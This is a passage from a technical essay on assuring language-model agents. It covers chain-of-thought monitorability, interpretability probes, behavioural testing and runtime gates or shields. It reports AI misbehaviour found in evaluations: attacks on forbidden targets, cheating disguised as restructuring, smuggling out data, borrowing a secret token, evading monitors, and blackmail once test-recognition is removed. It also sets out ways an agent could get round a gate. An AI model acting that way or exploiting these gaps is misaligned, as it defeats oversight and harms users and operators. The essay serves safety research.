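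Engineers could try to reduce the text to predicates, such as "this email contains an instruction". That worked for the Executive because the agent received only the predicate. A language model receives the whole email, and it may act differently on two emails that both contain an instruction. The abstraction would be sound only if the model treated all such emails alike, which is part of what engineers would be trying to verify. They could pass only the predicate to the model, but then it could no longer do most of the tasks people want it to do.

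### An instruction is not a guard

A BDI agent cannot select a plan whose guard is false, but an instruction to a language model is only one of many influences on its output.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes tests of a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Clearer wording made the behaviour much rarer but didn't eliminate it. In a set of runs that were more likely to go wrong, Astra discussed the limits of the task in its written reasoning every time, but still often went beyond them.

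### Are the written reasons the real ones?

The reason a BDI agent records is the one it acted on, because it would not have selected the plan if the guard had been false.

Many language models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. This text becomes part of the model's input, so it can affect what comes next. But much of the model's computation never appears in the text, and nothing in how the model is built guarantees that the text includes whatever influenced the answer.

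A model's notes are faithful to the extent that they reflect what influenced its answer, and monitorable to the extent that a reader can tell from them what the model is doing. A model could write faithful notes in a shorthand that no monitor understands. It could also give a false reason for editing a test file while stating plainly that it will edit the file, which is all a monitor needs to know. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues for testing the two properties separately, and points out that an agent adds a further link, from reasoning to action. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides monitoring into a chain of five conditions and proposes that developers publish an indicator for each. If several indicators fail at once, the earliest one in the chain shows where monitoring first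 broke down.

The usual test of faithfulness is to add a hint that should be irrelevant and see whether the answer changes. *CRoS* (2026) gives examples using mathematics problems. One hint is a block of fake metadata that gives a wrong answer and labels it peer-reviewed. In each example, two models answer correctly without the hint and switch to the wrong answer with it. One justifies the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. The other, which the researchers trained with a new reward meant to tie the reasoning to the answer, mentions the hint. Training can therefore make a model's reasoning disclose more of what influenced its answer, but these examples don't show how often it does.

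*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives rates for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer:

| Reasoning mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in two-thirds of these cases, compared with about one in eight for someone who also read the reasoning. The second figure may be too low, because the study looked for keywords, and text can mention a hint without indicating that the model relied on it.

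Faithfulness rates measured on one model also don't carry over to others, since *Lie to Me* (2026) found that faithfulness varied substantially between model families. In every family, models were less likely to acknowledge hints that applied social pressure than hints that involved breaking a rule.

### GPT-6 Astra writes less down

Monitorability has recently got worse in at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

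To measure this, OpenAI had each model perform tasks while GPT-5.6 Sol acted as a monitor and answered a question about what the model had done, such as whether a hint had influenced it. OpenAI gave the monitor only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything. The monitor's score depended on both how many real cases it caught and how many non-cases it correctly ruled out. With only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, although the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. It also generally did worse on Astra when given everything, but it did better when given only the actions and outputs.

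Most of the decline came from shorter notes, some of them empty, but some notes were misleading. In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent rationale. In coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra often described its cheating as ordinary restructuring of the code, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described its own as a way around the constraint.

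The better score for actions is only partly good news. In one test, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures. Astra scored better because it hid them in more conspicuous places, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra was trying less hard to hide them.

Astra can also control what it writes in its chain of thought far better than earlier models. OpenAI told the models to follow a rule there, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the rule in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Astra answered correctly, but its chain of thought described sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, which had nothing to do with how it found the answer.

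Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI told it to. OpenAI stresses that such findings come mostly from tests with such instructions, and that Astra is otherwise more likely than its predecessor to respect restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a hard task requires inside unrelated text; the question about the official needed only recall. If a task is too hard for a model to do without notes, the notes probably still have to contain some of the work, which makes them useful evidence. Monitors that read the notes still did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. But OpenAI found that Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any notes, so fewer tasks now require notes that monitors can read.

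The cause of the rise in control over the notes is uncertain. Astra uses a looped architecture, which passes data through the same layers more than once, allowing more computation between written words. OpenAI is quite confident that this architecture didn't cause the rise. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two small looped models with 4, 6 and 8 loops. In stress tests, their chains of thought became harder to monitor as the number of loops increased on logic, science and engineering tasks, but monitorability stayed fairly stable on five other tasks. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further.

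An alarming chain of thought is good evidence of a problem, but a clean one is much weaker evidence that there is no problem, since the model may have left out the relevant part. A BDI agent's log doesn't leave out relevant parts in this way.

### Reading the model's internal state

A monitor could also bypass the notes and look at what the model is computing. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, offer something that resembles a list of current beliefs. As a language model processes text, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers, called an activation. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, translates an activation into a ranking of the words that it makes the model more likely to produce, now or later:

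word scores = W · norm(J · h)

Here h is the activation, and J is the effect of a small change in h on the model's final layer, averaged over 1,000 passages of text. The norm step rescales the result, and W is the model's own table for converting the final layer into a score for each token.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the component for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, this kind of swap redirected the answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

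These results are better evidence than a chain of thought because the researchers changed the supposed belief and the conclusion changed with it. Beliefs work the same way in a BDI agent, where removing "intruder" from the database stops the agent from selecting the emergency plan.

The resemblance is only partial. A BDI agent checks all its guards against one database. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". When asked, the model named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The belief read with the lens was real, but it governed only some of the model's behaviour. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also says that these readable patterns are not involved in most of what a language model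 does.

The lens has other gaps. It can show only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate. A reading of "intruder", "left" and "clear" wouldn't tell an engineer whether the intruder is on the left or the left is clear. Some readings make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues say they would not rely on the lens alone to monitor a model, partly because well-practised bad behaviour might bypass the part of the model that the lens can read.

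Even a perfect lens would show only what the language model represents in the runs someone examines, whereas AJPF checks a BDI agent's beliefs in every state the agent can reach in the environment model.

### What tests of behaviour can show

The remaining option is to give the agent many tasks and count what goes wrong. In one such test, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each generate a new one. Another model simulated the tools. Astra's turns received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, or about one per 1,600 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's received 73.

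A count like this supports a statistical bound of the kind used for learned policies, but only for tasks sampled the same way. OpenAI also relied on a monitor that judged the chain of thought to identify misbehaviour. Since Astra's chain of thought reveals less, some of the improvement may reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Flags for credential searches rose even though the total fell.

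The choice of tasks can change whether an agent appears to stay within bounds. OpenAI placed a tempting but forbidden target beside some very hard cybersecurity problems. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI warned that this result doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary. In AISI's simulations, also set around hard cybersecurity problems, Astra did go out of bounds in 12% of runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet.

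Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In the simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded cases in which either model voiced this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that, because awareness was so common and testing time so short, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

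These figures cover only what the model wrote down. Gurnee and colleagues looked for signs that Sonnet 4.5 recognised a test without writing so, using a scenario in which it learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The unaltered model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the components for 28 words and word fragments connected with tests and fiction, it attempted blackmail in 13. It still refused in most of the altered runs, often on ethical grounds, so recognition of the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour. A tester who saw only the original 180 runs would have had no sign that removing these components could lead to blackmail.

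Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI notes that Astra often suspected its environment was simulated. If it attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, the tests overstate what it would do to real ones. A simple BDI agent like the Executive doesn't raise this problem, because it receives the same few predicates from a simulator as from a real sensor and cannot tell them apart.

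Test results also go out of date quickly. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark of 2,000 cases on which none of 16 popular agents scored above 60% for safety, but many people now use newer models that it didn't cover. The rate of control over written reasoning nearly quadrupled from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, so the older figure would have been a very poor estimate for Astra. Apollo had three days to test Astra and tested a near-final version. Engineers also have to recheck a hand-authored agent after a change, but AJPF covered the whole repaired Executive in about two hours.

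### Reliability at different task lengths

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled person would need, before a model's success rate falls to a given level. In December 2025, it estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about 27 minutes.

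That is a large drop in task length for a modest gain in reliability. If the model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 80% length would be about a third of its 50% length (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32), or roughly 93 minutes. The estimate of 27 minutes suggests that the model also failed quite a few short tasks. Newer models complete much longer tasks, but the 50% length is still little evidence of how far anyone can depend on them, and even at the 80% length a model fails one task in five.

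These figures measure task success, not conformance. An agent that gives up halfway counts as a failure even if it did no harm, and one that finishes the job counts as a success even if it used a password it had no permission to use.

### Faults for which nobody wrote a formula

Testing can catch behaviour nobody thought to prohibit, which is the best argument for it. In one of the simulated coding tasks, a user asked Astra to find out why some notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service. No formal property covered this, but OpenAI's monitor flagged it under a broad description of serious misbehaviour, as something that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". A model checker can't apply that standard, but a human reviewer or another language model can apply it to almost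 any task.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that testing alone can't provide systematic assurance, because nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures in advance. The guarantees they propose instead are bounds on probability, not proofs. They are right about testing, but formal verification has the same difficulty. The team behind the Executive wrote 23 requirements, and verification with AJPF could not have revealed a 24th that they had forgotten. Tests can reveal a missing requirement. Once someone has seen an agent borrow a token, for example, they can write a rule against it.

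## Which guarantees can an authored gate impose on an agent it cannot inspect?

An authored gate can guarantee limits on what an agent does, however the agent chooses its actions. It can't guarantee that the agent finishes its task or acts for the right reasons. The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the gate and its surroundings.

Engineers combine authored and learned parts in three main ways. An authored layer can make the choices while learned components supply its beliefs or carry out those choices, as when an image classifier reports an obstacle to a BDI agent. A language model can write a plan that a verifier checks before the system runs it. A learned agent can also make the choices while an authored gate allows, blocks or replaces each action it proposes. A gate is attractive for language-model agents because engineers can add one without understanding or rewriting the agent.

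### A cap on payments

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers an assistant that can send email and transfer money. One of its rules limits the total it may transfer to any one recipient in a day. Suppose the limit is 500. The gate records how much the assistant has already sent each recipient that day, and it allows a new payment only if

spent + amount ≤ 500

If the assistant proposes three payments to the same recipient, the gate responds like this:

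| Proposed payment | Sum the gate tests | Decision | Spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 + 300 = 300 | Allow | 300 |
| 250 | 300 + 250 = 550 | Block | 300 |
| 150 | 300 + 150 = 450 | Allow | 450 |

The blocked payment doesn't count towards the total, because no money moved.

It is easy to prove that the total never exceeds 500, because it starts each day at zero and the gate lets it rise only when the new total is within the limit. The proof doesn't depend on how the assistant behaves. When the Liverpool group verified the Executive, they let its sensors report almost anything at any time. An engineer verifying a gate can likewise treat the learned agent as part of the environment and let it propose anything. The proof then holds regardless of the model's size or training.

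The gate doesn't rank payments by importance. If the assistant had proposed the 250 first, the gate would have allowed it and the 150, and blocked the 300. The gate could also replace the payment of 250 with one of 200, the amount still available, but then it would have to block the 150, and someone who is owed 250 may have no use for part of it. Ray proves that replacing actions doesn't let a gate enforce any rule it couldn't enforce by blocking them, although a good replacement can leave the user better off than a refusal.

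### Five premises

To get from the proof about the gate to a claim about the whole system, an engineer needs five premises:

1. Every action that matters passes through the gate.
2. The gate's code correctly implements the rule.
3. The gate's inputs are true.
4. Whatever happens when the gate refuses an action is harmless.
5. The agent cannot alter the gate.

If all five hold, the agent never breaks the rule, and the gate does no damage by stopping it. Each premise can fail while the other four hold:

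| Premise that fails | Example | What is still guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Every action passes the gate | The assistant pays through a website instead of the payment tool | A cap on payments made with the tool |
| The code implements the rule | The code compares only the new amount with 500, so it allows 300 and then 250 | A cap on each single payment |
| The inputs are true | A faulty clock starts a new day at noon, and the assistant pays 500 before noon and 500 after | A cap for each day that the clock records |
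| Refusal is harmless | The gate blocks the second instalment of a deposit, and the user loses the first | The cap, but the user is worse off |
| The agent cannot alter the gate | The assistant resets the recorded total to zero | Nothing from then on |

The premise that every action passes the gate is probably the hardest to establish for a language-model agent. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule works only if its definition of "send" includes every way to send a message, and some of these may be deep in the system. An agent that can write and run its own code may have more ways to send one than anyone could list. METR reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had gone beyond their test the previous month and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

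Engineers can reduce the problem by controlling something that every route needs. If only the gate has the password to the bank account, a payment through the bank's website must also go through the gate. But if the password is available anywhere else, the agent may use it, as Astra did with the Slack token. A second copy of the assistant can also defeat the cap without trying to evade it, because if each copy has its own gate and record, each can send 500 to the same recipient.

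Schneider requires that the agent be unable to write to the gate's records or change its rules. Operating systems can provide this separation for ordinary programs, but an instruction in a language model's prompt doesn't, because the model that should obey the instruction is also the only thing that applies it.

Engineers can check the gate's code with the methods they use for other authored programs, but how much they can automate depends on the language they write the rules in. A basic check is whether a rule could ever block anything, since a rule that never does is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can determine this for every rule in a language with two counters that can go up and down and that rules can test for zero. A program can always determine it in a more restricted language, where counters only go up and rules compare them only with fixed numbers. Engineers can write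 the payment cap in that language, but not a rule such as "never pay out more than has come in", which compares one counter with another. A gate could still enforce that rule one payment at a time, but engineers would have no assurance that a tool can always analyse rules of that kind in advance.

A gate can read the amount and the recipient directly from the tool call. Other rules need a judgement, such as whether an email contains personal information, and a gate that relies on a fallible judge gives a weaker guarantee.

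Some inputs are also unavailable when a plan is first checked. Bensalem and colleagues describe a caregiver sending a robot to visit three rooms. A gate can check the plan against the caregiver's instructions before the robot moves. Checking whether a clinical procedure has closed one of the rooms requires the state of the building at the time, and checking the robot's speed requires measurements during the movement. They conclude that no single guardrail can certify all three conditions, and that safe deployment requires three separately certified layers. Their argument shows that the checks have to happen at different times, but not that they need three separate programs, since one gate that examines every action as it occurs could run them all. Bensalem and colleagues would count that gate as three layers inside one component, so the disagreement is mostly about how to organise the checks.

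### Why a gate can only forbid

Even when all five premises hold, there are rules that no gate can enforce. Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor can use only the steps taken so far, not what the program will do later or what it would have done with different inputs. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules for which every violation is detectable after finitely many steps.

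One of his examples is a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block everything the seller might do except deliver the service, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller may do nothing.

Ray extends the theory to agents whose tool calls can't be undone, so the gate has to decide on each proposal before it takes effect. The gate should be sound, meaning that the actions that take effect never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. It should also be transparent, meaning that it never blocks or changes anything when the agent's proposals all comply. Assuming that the gate's predicates are always right and that at least one course of action complies with the rule, Ray proves that a gate can be both sound and transparent if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate's program can work out from its record whether the next action would break it.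 The payment cap meets both conditions, as does a rule that the assistant must send nothing after the user revokes its access.

The gate cannot enforce the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" both soundly and transparently. If it blocks a proposed payment, it may have interfered with an assistant that was about to pay and then confirm, so it isn't transparent. If it allows the payment, the assistant may never confirm, so it isn't sound. Watching for longer doesn't help, because even after a thousand steps without a confirmation, the next step could be one, and the payment can no longer be blocked.

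The general proof follows the same pattern. If a run breaks the rule, but every finite prefix of it could still have been continued in a way that obeys the rule, then the gate cannot stop it. At each step, the gate has received only such a prefix, so transparency requires it to allow the next action. The whole run therefore takes effect.

This impossibility depends heavily on transparency. Without that requirement, a gate could ensure that every payment is confirmed by blocking all payments. Schneider notes that a monitor which enforces a strict policy also enforces any looser policy that the strict one implies, but may forbid actions that the looser one allows. The strictest policy permits nothing. A vendor's claim that a gate enforces a rule is therefore worth little unless the vendor also reports how many permitted actions the gate blocks.

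A more powerful monitor could hold the payment back and release it when the confirmation arrives. Edit automata, which are monitors that can suppress actions and insert them later (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005), can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. If the confirmation is a manager's approval, holding the payment works, but engineers could also rewrite the rule as "no payment before approval", which is a safety property that an ordinary gate can enforce. If the confirmation is the recipient's receipt, holding the payment prevents the receipt from ever arriving.

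A deadline doesn't solve the problem either. "Confirm every payment within 24 hours" is a safety property, because a timestamped recording can show a violation. But as Schneider points out, a monitor can stop a program but not time. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes later theory that separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A gate can enforce the rule about revoked access, even though it can't control when the user revokes access, because it can block the email that would break the rule. It can't enforce the 24-hour rule, because the passage of time breaks that rule and a gate can't prevent it.

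Rules about information are hard to enforce for a different reason. Suppose an assistant reads a confidential file and later writes an email. Whether the file influenced the email depends partly on what the assistant would have written if the file had been different, and a record of a single run can't show that. A monitor can enforce the stricter rule that the assistant sends nothing after it reads the file. That rule works, but it blocks every harmless email for the rest of the run.

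### Looking ahead with a shield

The payment cap is simple partly because an allowed payment never forces a violation later. Moving machines are different. Suppose a cart is rolling towards a wall. At each step, its controller can raise its speed by one, keep it the same or lower it by one, and the cart then moves that number of squares. If the cart is moving at speed v and brakes as hard as it can, it still covers

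(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 squares

before it stops. At speed 3 with six free squares ahead, its options are:

| Proposed action | Free squares left afterwards | Squares then needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up to 4 | 2 | 6 | Block |
| Stay at 3 | 3 | 3 | Allow |
| Slow to 2 | 4 | 1 | Allow |

Speeding up wouldn't cause a crash on that step, but it would make a later one unavoidable. A gate that blocked only the move into the wall would act too late, when no safe action was left.

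Researchers usually call a gate a shield when it looks ahead for a learned policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to build one automatically from a temporal-logic rule and a simplified model of the environment. The method is for reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards by trial and error, so the shield can also prevent unsafe actions during training. The shield doesn't depend on the details of the learning algorithm. In the experiments, agents with shields performed at least as well as those without, and in most cases learned better.

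The main drawback is that someone has to supply a model of the environment that specifies, at least approximately, which actions are unsafe in which situations. The shield is only as reliable as that model. If the floor is wet and the cart brakes half as hard as the model assumes, the shield above will let the cart stay at speed 3, and the cart will hit the wall.

Bensalem and colleagues object that the environments of language-model agents don't provide the known dynamics that shields require. This objection is strong against rules about outcomes. Nobody can predict what every command will do to a company's servers, so nobody can build a reliable shield for "never leave the servers in a state that we can't repair". The objection is much weaker against the payment cap, because that gate needs only a correct record of past payments and no model of what happens next. Engineers who want firm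 guarantees for a language-model agent should therefore write rules about recorded actions where they can, and accept weaker evidence about consequences.

### When refusing an action is dangerous

Refusing an action has no immediate effect for many software tools, but in flight it can be as dangerous as the action itself. If a gate blocks a bad avoidance manoeuvre without substituting another, the aircraft stays on its collision course.

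*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the Simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller that nobody can verify with a verified baseline controller. The advanced controller normally runs the system, but a verified decision module determines which of the two is in control at any time.

The decision module has to switch early enough for the baseline controller to succeed. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit. It is recoverable if the baseline controller, starting there, would keep the system in admissible states from then on. With full braking as the baseline, every state in which the cart hasn't hit the wall is admissible, but only those with at least v(v − 1)/2 free squares are recoverable. A common design shrinks the recoverable region by a margin, based on how much the state can change in one time step, and switches as soon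 as the system leaves the smaller region.

The baseline controller doesn't need to be able to do the advanced controller's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex, because a controller that only has to maintain or recover safety can be simple enough to verify. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the baseline in Auto GCAS, an automatic ground collision avoidance system, is a single predefined manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. In such arrangements, the baseline may override a neural network, complex software or a human pilot, whose reasoning nobody can verify line by line.

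A shield and a Simplex switch may respond differently to the same proposal. If the cart's controller proposes speed 4, a shield can lower it to 3 and leave the controller in charge, while a Simplex switch hands control to a baseline controller, here the brakes. In the traditional design, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the baseline controller then stays in control permanently, so the cart is safe but makes no deliveries. Phan and colleagues' version can return control to the neural network and retrain it while the system runs. They tested it on a rover that crosses a field of obstacles and on an artificial pancreas.

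Verifying the baseline controller in advance can be difficult too. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this verification with checks made while the system runs, so the baseline can itself be a neural network. The authored part that needs verifying is then mainly the check. In a case study of groups of F-16 aircraft, the method provably prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

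Simplex also makes the gate harder to build, because the authored parts have to work continuously. A payment gate can be designed so that no money moves if it crashes. But *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a Simplex system is safe only if the safety controller and decision module run correctly in every control cycle. An operating system fault that crashes either one can therefore endanger the machine, even if both programs are correct.

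Gates with fallback actions are harder to combine than gates that can only block. Two blocking gates together enforce both rules, because an action goes ahead only when both allow it. But if each gate has its own emergency manoeuvre, one may turn an aircraft left while the other turns it right, so engineers have to verify the combination.

Blocking a software agent's action can also cause harm. Suppose an agent takes a server offline to update it and then reaches a limit on the number of commands it may run. The gate blocks the command that would bring the server back, so customers are left without service even though the agent has broken no rule. In Ray's theorem, a blocked action has no external effect. This is enough to show that blocking never breaks a safety rule about the agent's actions, but not that blocking benefits anyone.

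For this server, an authored fallback could restore the previous version, but nobody can write a verified fallback for every half-finished task that an open-ended agent might leave behind. Bensalem and colleagues propose restricting the plan, handing over to a person or moving to a state of minimal risk. These are sensible, but a person who takes over may not have enough time and may make the wrong choice. Ray likewise counts a human decision as a safe replacement only if the person always chooses an action that follows the rule.

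### Which BDI guarantees transfer?

Only some of the properties that model checkers verified for the Executive and the satellite agent have a close counterpart for an agent behind a gate.

| Guarantee for a verified BDI agent | Counterpart with a gate around an agent nobody can inspect |
|---|---|
| It taxis only if it believes it has clearance | The gate blocks every order to taxi unless its own record shows clearance |
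| It eventually responds to an intruder | None from blocking, but an authored fallback can respond itself |
| It keeps its goal until it believes the mission is complete | None |
| It forms an intention to return when it believes it is off its path | None from blocking, but a fallback may be able to steer it back |
| Its log records the trigger and guard behind each choice | A log of why the gate allowed or refused each action |

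Limits on actions transfer best. The gate's version has an advantage over the original because its proof doesn't refer to the agent. If the developer replaces the language model with a newer one, the payment cap still holds without a new proof, provided that the new model can't get around the gate. But the new model may complete more or fewer tasks under the same limits.

The guarantee is still about choices given beliefs, but the beliefs are now in the gate's records. If the radio wrongly reports a clearance, the gate will allow the aircraft to taxi, just as the Executive would.

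The guarantee that an agent will pursue its goals doesn't transfer, because a gate that only refuses actions can't produce one the agent never proposes. An authored fallback controller with a clock can start the avoiding turn itself if the agent hasn't done so within two seconds of an alert. The system can then meet a deadline that the gate alone couldn't enforce, as long as the controls work and two seconds is soon enough, but the authored code has taken over the decision. Each duty engineers add this way needs its own trigger and tested response, so a system with many of them becomes more like a BDI agent with a learned assistant.

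A gate also can't guarantee anything about an agent's reasons. Fisher and colleagues wanted to prove that an agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be dangerous, but a gate treats careless and malicious proposals alike. If an agent proposes a forbidden payment a thousand times, the gate stops it every time. The log is useful evidence that something is wrong, but it isn't enough to tell whether the agent misunderstood the limit or was looking for a gap in it. The premise that every action passes through the gate therefore matters more, because an agent looking for a gap may eventually find one.

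With an uninspected agent, engineers also lose assurance about recovery. The satellite's agent had verified plans for what to do when a thruster failed. When a gate refuses an action, an uninspected agent may try something better, repeat itself or give up. Ray proves that engineers can't determine which it will do from records of the agent running without the gate, even if they also have scores for how well the gate's judge tells violations from permitted actions. Two agents can behave identically until the first refusal, after which one stops safely and the other proposes another violation. A gate with reliable predicates blocks that violation too, so the limit holds for both agents. But engineers have to run each agent with the gate in place to find out whether it still completes its task.

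## What happens to the guarantee when a learned model supplies the beliefs?

The proof about the agent's choices still holds, but it guarantees safety only when the beliefs are right. The verified junction agent enters only if it believes that there is a safe gap and no road user in the way. AJPF checked the agent's choices both with and without each belief, so the result doesn't depend on where the beliefs come from. Engineers could take them from an image classifier without a new proof. But if the classifier misses 2% of pedestrians, the car may pull out in front of that 2%.

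False beliefs can also satisfy a property, as with the stopping robot's covered camera. Luckcuck and colleagues give the example of proving that an agent eventually believes it has reached its goal. If a classifier reported the goal in every image, the agent would satisfy this property without moving. Dennis and colleagues assumed that the search robot's sensors were accurate, but engineers can't assume this of a classifier with known errors.

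### Which beliefs can a program compute?

For Ray's email and payments assistant, a program can check the payment cap and the revoked-access rule from its records. A third rule forbids the assistant from emailing personal data to anyone who isn't on an approved list. Deciding whether a text contains personal data takes judgement, so the gate has to rely on a fallible model, which Ray calls a judge.

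| Belief predicate | How the system decides | What can make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The payment exceeds the daily limit | Adds two numbers | A faulty record or clock |
| The recipient is on the approved list | Compares two strings | A wrong entry in the list |
| The user has revoked access | Reads a stored flag | A revocation that never reached the gate |
| The email contains personal data | A model scores the text | Unusual wording, or wording meant to mislead |
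| The object ahead is a pedestrian | A model classifies the image | Poor light or an unusual pose |

Some tasks need both kinds of check. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system that helps write reports on damaged medical devices. It uses exact rules to compare dates and identifiers in the generated text with the source, and these rules treat 03.11.2024 and 2024-11-03 as the same date. For free text, it uses a model's similarity scores. The system detected over 83% of the invented structured details and 72% of the invented statements. Exact rules work only if the software finds the details it should compare.

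### How small error rates add up

Suppose a judge misses 2% of violations and its errors are independent. If an agent proposes ten violating actions, the chance that the judge catches them all is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so at least one gets through about 18% of the time. Suppose the judge also wrongly blocks 1% of permitted actions. In a run with 40 permitted actions, the chance of no wrongful block is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so the judge blocks at least one permitted action in about 33% of such runs.

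Most agents don't propose a violation at every step. If each of H proposals has a probability q of being a violation, and the judge misses a share β of violations, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − qβ)ᴴ

With 50 proposals, a 10% chance that each is a violation and a 2% miss rate, this comes to about 9.5%.

An agent is more likely to get a violation past a judge if it keeps trying, but repeated attempts don't help against an exact rule. If the judge misses 2% of violations, an agent that proposes 35 has about an even chance of getting at least one through, while a payment cap blocks every attempt to exceed it.

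As with a learned policy's failures, these figures change if the errors are correlated. If the judge misses either all ten violations or none, the chance that any gets through is only 2%. But a judge that misses 2% of violations on average may still miss nearly all violations of one type, and an agent that finds this type can use it repeatedly.

Engineers could add a second judge and block whatever either one flags. If each judge misses 2% of violations and wrongly blocks 1% of permitted actions, the pair misses between 0% and 2% of violations and wrongly blocks between 1% and 2% of permitted actions. The second judge helps only if it catches violations the first one misses, and two models with similar training may miss the same ones.

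### Misses against false blocks

A judge usually gives each action a risk score, and the gate blocks any action that scores at or above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more violations but also blocks more permitted actions. Ray illustrates this with a simulated judge whose scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for permitted actions and on 2.5 for violations, each with a standard deviation of 1. For that judge, the trade-off works out as follows:

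| Violations missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 2% | 33% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 72% |

Long runs require a stricter threshold. In a run of 20 violating proposals, the chance that any gets through stays below 5% only if the simulated judge's miss rate is below about 0.26%. At that threshold, the judge would block about 62% of permitted actions.

Ray calls the lowest possible false-block rate at each miss rate the frontier. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, a gate reaches the frontier by blocking the actions whose observed features are most likely among violations relative to permitted actions. No combination of models or extra processing can do better with the same information.

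More information can improve the frontier. Ray made two versions of each of 123 tool calls, keeping the call and the text the same. The instruction came from the user in one version and from untrusted tool output in the other, so the call alone could not distinguish them. Given the context, a 7-billion-parameter judge scored the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter judge did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the other 108.

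### What calibration can guarantee

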